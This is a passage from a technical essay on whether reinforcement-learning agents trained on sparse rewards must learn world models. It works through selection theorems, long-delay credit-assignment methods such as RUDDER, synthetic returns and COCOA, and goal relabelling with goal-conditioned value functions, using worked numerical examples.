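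An agent may need a much simpler model to predict its own experience than to predict the results of every possible series of actions. In one example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1. One action sets it at random, another leaves it alone, and after each step the agent gets an unreliable reading of it. Predicting the readings for every possible series of actions takes a model with infinitely many states, because each new reading of an undisturbed bit shifts the odds a little further. But if the agent never leaves the bit alone for more than two steps in a row, only a few of these odds occur, and a finite model can predict the readings. An agent with fixed habits could therefore predict its own experience perfectly without knowing what would happen if it acted differently.

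The memorised code does carry some information about the lock. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much an optimal policy reveals in general. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about an environment with S states and A actions, and who then learns which policy is optimal there for a given reward. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best. Each of the Aˢ possible policies is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and learning which one is best gives the observer

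S · log₂ A

bits of information. For five states and ten actions this is 16.6 bits, exactly enough to write down one digit for each state. A full description of such an environment would need 200 separate transition probabilities.

The reward function does not appear in this formula. Any non-constant reward gives the same result, whether it is given at a single state or differs at every state, so a sparser reward does not make the optimal policy more informative. A simple optimal policy is also as informative as a complex one. If "always press 3" is optimal, an observer who learns this gains as many bits as they would from learning any other optimal policy. The observer gains these bits by knowing that the policy is optimal, and the agent need not represent that fact anywhere. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form an internal model would take, and their proof covers only exactly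 optimal, deterministic policies without memory.

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the influential good regulator theorem in 1970, claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, its unpredictability) must have a deterministic policy. The "model" is just the rule that assigns an action to each state, and this rule may assign the same action to all of them. Even a policy of always pressing 3 would therefore count as a model of the lock if the code were 33333.

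### What competence at many goals requires

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming far more than success at one task. Their environment is a controlled Markov process, which has no reward and consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability P that a given action in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in.

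The agent is given simple or composite goals. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, on the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals to achieve in order, or a choice among several such sequences. Its depth is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. The agent qualifies if, for every goal up to some depth n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

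The proof recovers one transition probability at a time by offering the agent a choice of two bets. Suppose that moving up from a slippery square s leads to s′ with an unknown probability P. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways:

- go left first, then land on s′ in at most k of 50 tries;
- go right first, then land on s′ in more than k of 50 tries.

The agent's first move shows whether it has bet on "more than k" successes or "at most k". When k is small, "more than k" is the better bet, and when k is close to 50, "at most k" is better. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is within one of 50P, so if it switches at k = 35, P must be about 0.7. A less reliable agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but a badly wrong bet would push its failure rate above δ.

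Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome gives a complete model. For n greater than 1, the error of each estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.04, the error bound is about 0.72 at depth 2, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 50 the bound falls to about 0.10. Greater depth can make up for poor reliability, since an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one reaches the same bound at a depth of about 500. Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.04 and depth 50, the bound is about 0.02, which is twice the probability being estimated.

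Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must learn a world model to generalise to long-horizon tasks, whatever its training method. They also prove that the policy of a perfectly short-sighted agent, whose goals must all be met on the next step, places no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead to the desired states. Its choices are always compatible with a world in which all actions have the same effect, and in that world any given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

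The method was tested on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Ten agents were trained at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For queries of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least experience to 0.034 with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. Even so, the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04.

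This is good evidence that the extraction method works on imperfect agents, but little evidence about how world models arise. The agents were model-based by design, estimating the transition probabilities from experience and using them to calculate their actions. The extraction method used only the agents' choices, but it had a model to find because the experimenters had designed the agents to build one. No agent learned from reward, sparse or dense.

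### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorem requires competence at every goal up to a given depth, which no real agent has. *What Capable Agents Must Know* replaces this with low average regret over a set of bets and also allows the agent to choose at random. If the better of two complementary bets succeeds with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its regret is

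δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

When the better bet succeeds 75% of the time, a regret of 0.04 means the agent picks the worse one only 6% of the time. When the better bet succeeds 51% of the time, the agent could pick the worse one every time and still have a regret below 0.04. An agent with low regret must therefore usually choose correctly when one bet is clearly better, but not when the two are nearly even. Averaged over many bets, its choices are enough to recover approximate transition probabilities.

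The paper calls its results selection theorems, a term from a 2021 post by the researcher John Wentworth. A selection theorem infers an agent's internal structure from its good performance. If a process selects agents for performance, the agents it keeps must have that structure, whether the process is gradient training, evolution or a search through random programs. Whether the process would ever find such an agent is a separate question, which depends on the discovery premise.

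Other theorems cover agents that see only part of their surroundings. In these, the agent bets on what it would observe after a fixed series of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with high confidence. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must lose on at least one of them, so low regret requires a memory that does.

Earning the reward does not require an agent to make distinctions that the bets never test. A perfect record on even-odds bets shows only whether each event is more or less likely than not, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 call for the same choice. To recover the probability itself, an experimenter has to offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds. The paper also has to assume that each of the two answers is sometimes clearly right. Otherwise,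 an agent could do well by always giving the same answer, without knowing anything, as in the good regulator theorem.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem in similar directions, but uses a worst-case failure rate instead of an average. For agents that choose at random, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two bets at random. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative strings are enough, whereas the original goals list a separate string for every order in which successes and failures could occur.

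Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extension to partial observability holds even in an environment where every state looks the same. The agent's first move commits it to one of the bets, and after that it can do no better than move at random. The goals have no deadline, so random movement will eventually produce the required number of tries. The agent needs to reason only about its first move, and it may meet its goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking time.

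This also makes the original theorem less surprising. Its goals are in effect questions about transition probabilities, so an agent that does well on all of them must have the answers somewhere. Few ordinary tasks depend on whether an event will happen more than 35 times in 50 tries. Richens and colleagues anticipate this objection, and reply that the proof uses only a small set of simple goals and that other sets would probably work too. That may be right, but each set would need its own proof, and a single goal with a sparse reward is an unpromising candidate.

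A narrower range of goals should lead to a narrower world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for robots that carry out instructions that make sense in many tasks, such as picking up a block. A robot that reliably achieves the intended results of such instructions must have a partial world model, which covers the situations where the actions work and may leave out the rest.

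In tabletop tasks, a robot also earned more reward with a partial model than with a full one. The partial model was a language model that predicted only the outcomes of workable actions, which left the robot's search fewer options to consider. The restriction has to be right, because the search failed badly when it had a perfect simulator but a faulty list of workable actions. This suggests that asking whether an agent trained on a single task has a world model is too coarse, since the agent may have an accurate model of only the few things its task depends on.

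### Where a single sparse goal fits

A sparse reward usually comes late, but a goal that takes many steps isn't necessarily deep. Depth is the number of simple goals in a sequence, however many steps they take. "Eventually reach the exit" has a depth of 1 whether the exit is 3 or 3,000 moves away. Agents with deep goals need a world model, while short-sighted agents with immediate goals do not. But this result doesn't show that an agent needs a model to earn a sparse reward, because the reward can come late even when the goal is shallow.

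The main theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and the theorem about short-sighted agents covers only goals that are due on the next step, so neither helps with the goal of reaching a single distant exit. A stronger proof could not close the gap for goals of this type, at least if the agent may act at random, because random wandering is certain to reach the exit eventually if there is no deadline. For example, the agent that takes 111,000 presses always achieves the goal "eventually open the lock".

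In practice, a time limit or a discount would distinguish that agent from the one that takes five presses. But the faster agent only needs to know the code, so a time limit would require that knowledge but not a world model.

The theorems also apply equally to agents trained with sparse and dense reward, because they start from a finished policy and its success rate. Any agent with the required competence has a world model, whether it was rewarded at every step or only at the end. The theorems therefore can't show that sparse reward selects for world models more strongly than dense reward does. They might still matter to the argument if sparse reward led to competence at a wider range of goals, but nothing in them suggests that it would.

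### Changing the code, the start or the goal

The lock can require more knowledge while its reward stays just as sparse. The smallest change is to start some episodes with two or three digits already entered. An agent that presses five memorised digits without looking will then often fail, while one that checks its current position and presses the matching digit will succeed. The second agent still needs to know only the code.

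If the code changes in every episode and appears on a display, memorising it is useless. A table of all the codes would have 100,000 rows, but the agent can just copy the displayed digits in order. Varying the code therefore prevents memorisation without requiring the agent to predict anything. New mazes don't offer such an easy rule, so the type of variety matters as well as the amount.

If the code changes and stays hidden, the agent has to find each digit by trial and error, and every mistake sends it back to the start. An agent that remembers which digits have worked and which it has ruled out opens the lock in about 73 presses on average. Without memory, it can do no better than pressing at random, which takes about 111,000 presses. The theorem on memory applies here because the agent sees the same starting position after a mistake whatever it has learned, yet the right next press depends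 on what it has learned. MysteryPath, a game with an invisible path, has a similar structure, and agents without memory almost never reached its goal.

The agent's memory of which digit leads onward from each position in the hidden code is a small world model, learned within the episode. Sparse reward makes this model necessary in the sense that no agent will open the lock quickly without it. But the agent doesn't have to plan with it. It can follow a fixed rule of repeating the digits that worked, then trying the next one it hasn't ruled out.

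The main theorem can apply to the lock if the goal varies. One episode might reward the agent for opening the lock, another for stopping after three correct digits, and another for going from the fourth position back to the start and then returning to the fourth. The last goal requires the agent to know that a wrong digit sends it back to the start. With a rich enough range of such goals, the agent's choices would reveal what every digit does in every position, which is fifty facts instead of five. Every press has a deterministic outcome, so P is always 0 or 1, and the error bound is zero for any failure rate below 1.

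### Having a model without planning

Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows an agent has a world model, not that it plans. The same limit applies to any proof that starts from behaviour alone. A large enough lookup table can behave exactly like a perfect planner, so no such proof can show that an agent plans, however demanding the behaviour is.

A theorem would have to limit the agent's memory or computing time to rule out the table. Such limits are realistic, since a neural network has a fixed number of weights and may face more situations than it could store. But they don't directly imply planning either. A different lock, for example, has five dials and ten buttons, and each button turns every dial by some number of places. The numbers change in every episode, the agent sees them, and it gets a reward only when all the dials read zero. There are 10⁵⁰ possible sets of numbers,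 so no network could store a solution for each. To open the lock, an agent has to use the numbers, which describe what its actions do.

The agent still doesn't have to compare possible futures. The order of the presses doesn't affect where the dials end up, so the agent can solve a set of equations for how many times to press each button. A planner that imagined sequences of presses and checked where they led would also open the lock, but with unnecessary work. The necessity premise holds only for tasks that have no such shortcut and too many variations to memorise, and it is rarely obvious in advance whether a task is like this. An agent can also succeed at many goals without simulating anything by using a goal-conditioned value function, which estimates how good each action is for reaching each goal.

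Evidence that a network plans therefore has to come from inside it, as it did for the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied.

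## Assigning credit over long delays without planning

An agent trained on sparse reward often has to take actions that bring no reward until much later. It can learn to do this without foresight, because the training algorithm can connect an action to the reward after the episode ends and make the agent more likely to repeat the action. The agent then acts out of habit, without predicting what the action will lead to. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward.

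### The key and the door

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, introduced a task that later work has used repeatedly. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, built a simple grid version of it. The agent spends 15 steps in a room with a key, which it can pick up for no reward. It then spends 60 steps in a second room, where each apple it collects gives a reward of 1. In the last room it has up to 10 steps to open a door, which gives a reward of 5 if it has the key and nothing otherwise.

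A policy can earn the full return by walking to the key, the apples or the door whenever it sees them. It doesn't have to remember whether it took the key, because walking to the door is the best choice in the last room whatever happened earlier, as Hung and colleagues point out. The difficulty is all in training, when the algorithm has to discover that the key was worth picking up.

One-step value updates carry this information back only one step per success. Each update changes the estimated value V of the current state by

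α · (r + γV(next state) − V(current state)),

where r is the reward just received, γ the discount and α the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and no discount, the estimate 70 steps before the door reaches half its final value after about 700 successful episodes.

The algorithm could instead credit each action with all the reward that followed it. The door's 5 points then reach the key in a single episode, but so do the points from the apples, which have nothing to do with the key. Suppose the apple total varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 25 points, about the level in one of Hung and colleagues' tasks. It takes about 200 episodes with the key and 200 without before a difference of 5 points exceeds twice its standard error. Hung and colleagues show that the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy update is approximately

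‖average update‖² / (C · apple variance + other variance),

where C does not depend on the rewards. Once the apples dominate the noise, doubling their variance halves the ratio. Vastola and Rajan's finding that delay slows learning less than rarity does came from a model that averages such noise away.

Designers usually reduce the noise by discounting later rewards, but this also shrinks the delayed reward the agent has to learn from. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away to about 0.004%.

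### Traces that fade with time

Eligibility traces, which date from the 1980s, are a compromise between one-step updates and full returns. The algorithm keeps a number e(s) for every state. At each step it multiplies all these numbers by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the number for the state the agent is in. It then changes every state's value by

α · δ · e(s),

where δ is the bracketed error in the one-step update. When the door opens, every state on the way there gains some value at once, and recent states gain the most. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step updates, and setting it to 1 gives full returns. Many current algorithms use a similar weighting to train a policy network.

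Traces assign credit by recency, so a cause can get less credit than an irrelevant event that happened later. With λ at 0.9 and no discount, picking up the key 70 steps before the door opens gets a weight of about 0.0006, while an irrelevant step just before it opens gets 0.9. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) criticizes these methods for using time as the only measure of relevance. Later methods try to learn which events matter. Traces are still used, though. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), on language-model agents with long tasks, cites a 2026 method that applies them selectively.

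### Moving the reward to the key

If the algorithm could pay the agent at the moment it picks up the key, the delay would no longer matter. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, do this by training a recurrent network to predict, at every step of a finished episode, what the episode's total return will be. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the new reward for that step is

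gₜ − gₜ₋₁.

Suppose an agent early in training happens to pick up the key in half of its episodes and always opens the door when it has the key. Ignoring the apples, the predicted return starts at 2.5. Picking up the key raises the prediction to 5, so that step now receives a reward of 2.5. Leaving the room without the key lowers it to 0, so that step receives −2.5. Opening the door receives no reward because the prediction was already 5. A correction at the end of the episode makes up for any prediction errors, so the total return and the best policy stay the same.

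Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested this on a grid with a time bomb. An agent that visits the bomb has an even chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode, but it gets a small penalty for each step toward the bomb and a small reward for each step away. RUDDER's lead over learning with eligibility traces appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. The gains were more modest on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER finished with a higher score than the same algorithm without redistribution on 29 and a lower score on 23. It did considerably better on four games selected for their delayed rewards. Later methods simplified the redistribution. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), one spreads the return evenly over all steps, and another learns rewards for random subsets of steps that add up to the return.

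Temporal value transport, the method that Hung and colleagues proposed along with the task, uses the agent's own memory to find the connection. Their agent stores a record of each step and can retrieve old records by similarity. To predict its return in front of the door, it has to know whether it took the key, so training on that prediction teaches it to retrieve the record of the key room. When a retrieval at a late time t₃ is strong enough, the algorithm adds the value estimated there to the return for the earlier time t₁ that the agent recalled:

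r(t₁) + γV(t₁ + 1) + αV(t₃).

Here α sets how much value is carried back. In Hung and colleagues' main comparison, only the agent with this addition reliably picked up the key. But an ordinary recurrent agent with no discount also learned to pick it up when the apple reward varied little, so the addition was needed only because the apple reward was noisy.

The same method produced behaviour that looks much more like foresight. In one task, the agent had to find a coloured square in a small maze, collect apples for 30 seconds, and then choose the matching colour. It learned to search for the square and face it. In another, it learned to sweep through six possible locations and touch three objects. Touching them revealed which would be worth collecting later. This behaviour is not good evidence that the agent was gathering information for a plan, because training could have produced it simply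 by reinforcing searches that had led to reward.

Raposo and colleagues replaced memory retrieval with a regression. Their network predicts the reward at each time t from the current state and the sum of contributions from all earlier states, by minimising

(rₜ − g(sₜ) · Σ c(sₖ) − b(sₜ))².

The term b(sₜ) is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone, c(sₖ) is the contribution of an earlier state, and the gate g(sₜ), between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states count toward the current reward. Because c depends only on the state the agent is in, the algorithm can add it to the reward immediately as a "synthetic return", long before the door appears. In the key task, c rose sharply when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero during the apple phase. The agent learned to take the key, but the same agent without synthetic returns did not do so consistently.

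On the Atari game Skiing, which penalises missed gates only at the end of a run, the best agent using synthetic returns reached human performance in about 25 times fewer steps than the previous best. It trained on the synthetic returns instead of the game's own reward. Results varied widely between training runs, and Raposo and colleagues warn that the method cannot guarantee correct credit when several earlier states predict the same reward.

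### Inferring the action from the outcome

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and estimate which action probably led to it. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and h(a | s, y) the probability that it took a, given that it later reached state y. Each later reward then counts toward the action with weight

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) − 1.

If the agent takes the key in half of all episodes but in every episode where the door opens, the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the weight is 2 − 1 = +1. The weight for leaving the key is −1. An action that makes no difference to reaching y has a weight of zero, however recent it was. The algorithm learns h by training a network to predict, from the two states, which action the agent took.

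In one test, an initial choice determined whether the episode ended in a reward or a penalty, and the states in between looked the same either way. Value estimates based on only the next three steps failed because they could not distinguish the two branches. Full returns worked until random rewards were added along the way. The hindsight method that used later states was the most robust to this noise.

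The method can credit an action for a reward that the action did not affect. In the key task, an apple is equally available with or without the key, but the state in which the agent eats it may show that the agent is carrying the key. The network can then infer from that state that the agent picked up the key, so the algorithm credits that action for the apple. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that a simplified version of the method is no better than REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state.

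Their own method, COCOA, replaces the later state with the later reward, or with learned features of the object that gave it. The weight becomes

p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1,

where u is the rewarding outcome. For apples, it is zero. With 100 steps between key and door, COCOA learned from fewer episodes than the alternatives, while the state-based method did little better than REINFORCE. If an apple paid as much as the treasure behind the door, the version that used only the size of the reward got worse, because it could not tell the two apart. The version that used learned features still performed well.

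*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) assigns credit by rerunning parts of an episode. The method replaces some of the agent's actions with new samples from its policy, keeps chance events the same wherever the rerun matches the original, and measures how much the return changes. An action's credit is a weighted average of its effect over all combinations of the other actions, with weights taken from a game theory formula for dividing a joint payoff fairly.

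One test of a new credit-assignment method used a chain where the agent must make T correct moves in a row to earn a reward of 1, and can end the episode at any point for a smaller immediate reward. Every run started with one successful episode in storage, so the agents did not have to find the reward by luck. All ten comparison methods, including RUDDER, synthetic returns and COCOA, had collapsed by T = 15. The new method kept working on longer chains when it also replayed the most important parts of past episodes more often, although it deteriorated on the longest. It needed fewer episodes but not fewer simulated steps in total, because it reran each episode 16 times.

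The length of a delay is a poor measure of how hard credit assignment will be. COCOA could bridge 100 steps in the key task but not 15 in the chain task. The key task has one important early action followed by a long stretch of irrelevant ones, which COCOA can learn to ignore. In the chain task, every action matters, and each step offers a tempting chance to leave the chain.

### Remembering is a separate problem

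A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can attend directly to any earlier step in its input, so it might solve credit assignment over long delays. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* by separating two lengths. A policy's memory length is how far back it has to look to choose its action. A task's credit assignment length is, roughly, how many steps of reward the algorithm has to add up before the best action looks better than the others.

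The experiments used two versions of a T-shaped maze. In the first, the agent saw a signal at the start that indicated which way to turn at the far end. It lost a little reward immediately for any delay on the way, so the task needed a long memory but a credit assignment length of only 1. Transformers solved it with 1,500 steps between signal and turn, while the older LSTM networks began to fail at 250. In the second version, the signal was one step to the left of the start, so the agent had to make a move that would be rewarded only at the end. Both types of network failed at 250 steps.

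The transformer could retain the signal over that distance, so memory was not the obstacle. The transformer did help assign credit over about 100 steps, and a second layer helped further, but adding more layers did not solve the longer tasks. These were small transformers trained with ordinary value updates, so the same architecture might still do well with a better training algorithm.

By contrast, Ni and colleagues classify the key task as needing credit assignment over the whole episode but only a short policy memory. A task can therefore be hard to learn because it needs very long credit assignment, yet still have a solution that responds only to what is in front of the agent.

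### Language-model agents rewarded at the end

Language-model agents now face the same problem when they browse the web, write software or use other tools. In *Self-Credit* (2026), a model receives a question, then repeatedly writes some reasoning, takes an action and reads the result. It gets a reward of 1 or 0 after its final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that such attempts often take from 10 to more than 100 turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

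GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If a wrong tool call on the third turn ruins the attempt, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates credit for each turn. With this method, a model learned faster and got better at using search tools, without first being trained on demonstrations.

Several recent methods adapt the older ideas. *GraphHCA* (2026) applies hindsight credit without a network that guesses past actions. If the outcome of interest is success, the hindsight ratio becomes

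P(success from the next state) / P(success from the current state).

An action that raises the chance of success from 20% to 60% has a ratio of 3. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for the single step, and weights the two by how improbable the model's response was. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared on two benchmarks, one of simulated household tasks and one of online shopping.

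Such methods can learn only so much from transcripts. In a simple case adapted from a proof by Zhang, a hidden coin toss decides which of two tools an agent uses, and the agent always succeeds. Tool A might always work while tool B works only when the coin selects it, or the reverse might be true. The transcripts would be identical either way, so they cannot show which tool is better. To find out, a researcher would have to restore the situation and try the other tool.

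Unlike the agents in the key task, language models usually write out reasoning before they act, and they have a great deal of knowledge from pretraining. A credit method that involves no planning may therefore still train a policy that plans. These methods show that a policy doesn't need to plan to learn from a distant reward, but they don't show that the trained policy won't plan.

### When the door moves

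The methods differ in what they learn, but most of what they learn has no role once training ends.

| Method | What it learns to predict | What stays in use after training |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility traces | Expected return | The policy, or the value function if it selects the actions; the traces go |
| RUDDER | The episode's total return, from the steps so far | The policy only |
| Temporal value transport | Expected return, and a reconstruction of the current observation | The policy and its memory |
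| Synthetic returns | How much a state adds to a later reward | The policy only |
| Hindsight credit assignment | The action taken, given a later state or return | The policy only |
| COCOA | The action taken, given a later reward | The policy only |
| Counterfactual Shapley credit | Expected return, with reruns of the episode | The policy only |
| Transformers with value updates | Expected return, given the history | The transformer, which still reads the history |

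A policy that takes the key out of habit can cope with some changes. Raposo and colleagues placed the key at random in every episode, and their agent could still walk to it. It could likewise handle a door that moved around the last room.

A change that affects an earlier choice is harder. Suppose the key room has two exits, and only the right-hand one led to the door during training. The agent learns to take the key and go right. If someone then moves the door behind the left-hand exit, the agent will still go right, even if it has just been shown the door's new position, because a pure habit doesn't connect the door's position to the choice of exit. To change the habit, the agent would have to go left by chance, succeed and be trained on the result. It would also keep fetching the key if the door no longer had a lock. A planner could update its model and choose correctly on the next attempt.

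As with the lock whose code was on display, varied training might remove this weakness without producing a planner, because an agent that saw the door's position at the start could learn to leave by the exit on that side.

Defenders of the necessity premise can reply that these methods have not done without a model, since several of them learn one that runs backward. Meulemans and colleagues describe COCOA as model-based and call its network an inverse dynamics model. The connection to ordinary prediction is close. By Bayes' rule, Harutyunyan and colleagues' hindsight ratio equals

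P(reaching y | s, a) / P(reaching y | s),

so it contains information about what actions lead to. But it is less than a full forward model. A ratio of 2 could mean that an action raises the chance of reaching y from 10% to 20%, or from 50% to 100%.

The backward model also belongs to the training algorithm. Harutyunyan and colleagues state that they use the hindsight distribution only to assign credit and that the agent never acts on it. The model also would not help much when the door moved, because it describes the old environment under the old policy. The reply is therefore a good argument that a model often helps agents learn efficiently over long delays, but it does not show that the trained agent needs one.

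A model of the environment's dynamics is optional even during training. RUDDER predicts returns rather than states, and Hung and colleagues' ordinary recurrent agent learned the key task from undiscounted returns when there was little noise. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) notes that COCOA needs a learned model to assess what would have happened otherwise, and offers, for small environments, a test that needs only event counts.

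The policy could still acquire a world model through layers it shares with the parts of the system used for training. In Hung and colleagues' agent, training to reconstruct observations shaped the memories that the policy used, and agents without this objective did worse on a memory task. However, the objective trains the network to represent current observations rather than predict future ones. If a similar objective did produce a world model in the policy, that would be evidence against the source premise.

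## Goal relabelling and goal-conditioned value functions

Credit-assignment methods need at least one success. Goal relabelling also trains on failures, by treating whatever state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Agents have learned some tasks with very sparse rewards this way. Their value functions closely resemble world models, so these agents are an obvious place to look for evidence that sparse reward produces such models.

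### Learning from the wrong destination

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added the goal as a second input to the value function, so that V(s, g) estimates the return from state s when the goal is g. A universal value function can be trained from observed rewards alone, and they showed that it can generalise to goals not used in training. In slides on the work, they present such functions as forecasts about the environment that depend on how the agent behaves, such as how much battery time remains if the agent keeps moving.

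The goal input doesn't help much if the agent never reaches any of its goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each episode starts with a random row and a random target. The agent flips one bit per step for n steps and receives a reward of −1 at each step until the row matches the target. Each row that a random agent visits has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being the target, so the agent succeeds in at most about one episode in 600 with 13 bits, and in fewer than one in 20 trillion with 50 bits. Exploration bonuses don't help, because there are too many rows to visit.

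Suppose a row of three bits starts at 000 and the goal is 111. The agent flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again, and ends at 010. Every step received the same reward, so the episode gives no reason to prefer one move to another. Hindsight experience replay stores this episode along with a copy in which the goal was 010. In the copy the last move succeeds, so training raises the value of flipping the first bit of 110 when the goal is 010. The copy is valid because the goal affects which bits the agent flips but not what flipping a bit does. The method needs a reward rule that applies to any goal and a training algorithm that can learn about one goal from moves made in pursuit of another.

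DQN, a standard algorithm for learning values, solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) reports a similar pattern for algorithms that adjust the policy directly. These algorithms learned excellent policies for 8 bits without hindsight, but hindsight became important at 16 bits.

Agents that plan ahead can still need relabelling. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, added it to an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing system that searches through possible moves before each choice. On 50-bit rows, the agent struggled when training included too few relabelled samples. Searching a few moves ahead presumably doesn't help if the search reaches no rewarded positions and the value function has learned nothing yet.

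The fifty-bit task is hard to explore, but solving it takes no foresight. The best policy is to flip any bit that differs from the target, in any order. A network can do this for every target by comparing the current row with the target row, so success on this task is not evidence of planning.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. For lifting, though, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling helped even when the target never changed. Simple rewards for bringing the object closer to the target failed with or without relabelling, and sometimes the arm learned not to touch the box.

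Substitute goals worked best when they were states the arm reached later in the same episode, and worst when they were states from anywhere in training. With goals from later in the episode, the value function trains on which states tend to follow which actions, and this is close to training a predictive model.

### When a value is a prediction

With a suitable reward, a goal-conditioned value function is exactly a prediction of future states. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

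r(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) · P(next state = g | s, a),

where γ is the discount. The value Q(s, a, g) of taking action a in state s is the discounted sum of these rewards:

Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) · [P₁(g) + γP₂(g) + γ²P₃(g) + …],

where Pₖ(g) is the probability that the agent is at g after k steps. The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. Q is therefore the probability of finding the agent at g at a random future time, when nearer times are more likely than distant ones. With γ = 0.95, the average time is 20 steps ahead.

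The same quantity can be written as a recursion, which Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, use to train on single moves:

Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) · P(next state = g | s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′, g)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over both. At γ = 0 the second term disappears, and Q is the probability that the action leads straight to g. A table of Q for every state, action and goal would then be a complete one-step world model.

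### A chain of four squares

Suppose an agent moves along a row of four squares, numbered 1 to 4. A move left or right succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. It also stays where it is if it tries to move off either end. The table gives Q(2, right, g), the value of moving right from square 2, for each possible goal g.

| Discount and later behaviour | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
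|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5, then always right | 0 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| γ = 0.5, then always left | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 |

The first row contains the transition probabilities. The other two describe the same move in the same world, but they differ because the agent behaves differently afterwards. For a fixed policy, such predictions are a form of the successor representation. A goal-conditioned agent changes its policy with the goal, so its value for square 4 reflects a policy of continuing right, while its value for square 1 reflects a policy of turning back.

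A discount above zero also mixes time scales. With γ = 0.5, a value of 0.5 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive in two steps and stay there, or that it has an even chance of arriving in one step and will otherwise never arrive. A planner might need to distinguish between these cases.

The value function contains even less information if the episode ends at the goal, the agent follows the best policy and there is no discount, because each value is then the probability of ever reaching the goal. In the chain, this probability is 1 for every starting square and goal, whether moves succeed 80% or 30% of the time. The values therefore show which goals the agent can reach, but not how often its moves succeed.

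Discounted values lose less information. Someone with an exact table of these values for every state, action and goal could often solve a set of linear equations for the transition probabilities, much as Richens and colleagues recover a model from an agent's choices. But a trained network gives only approximate values, and the agent doesn't perform this calculation when it acts.

### Training value functions to predict

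Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Models*, avoid mixing time scales by replacing the discount with a countdown τ. Their value function estimates how close the agent will be to g when the countdown ends, if it tries to get there:

- if τ = 0, Q(s, a, g, τ) is minus the expected distance between the next state and g;
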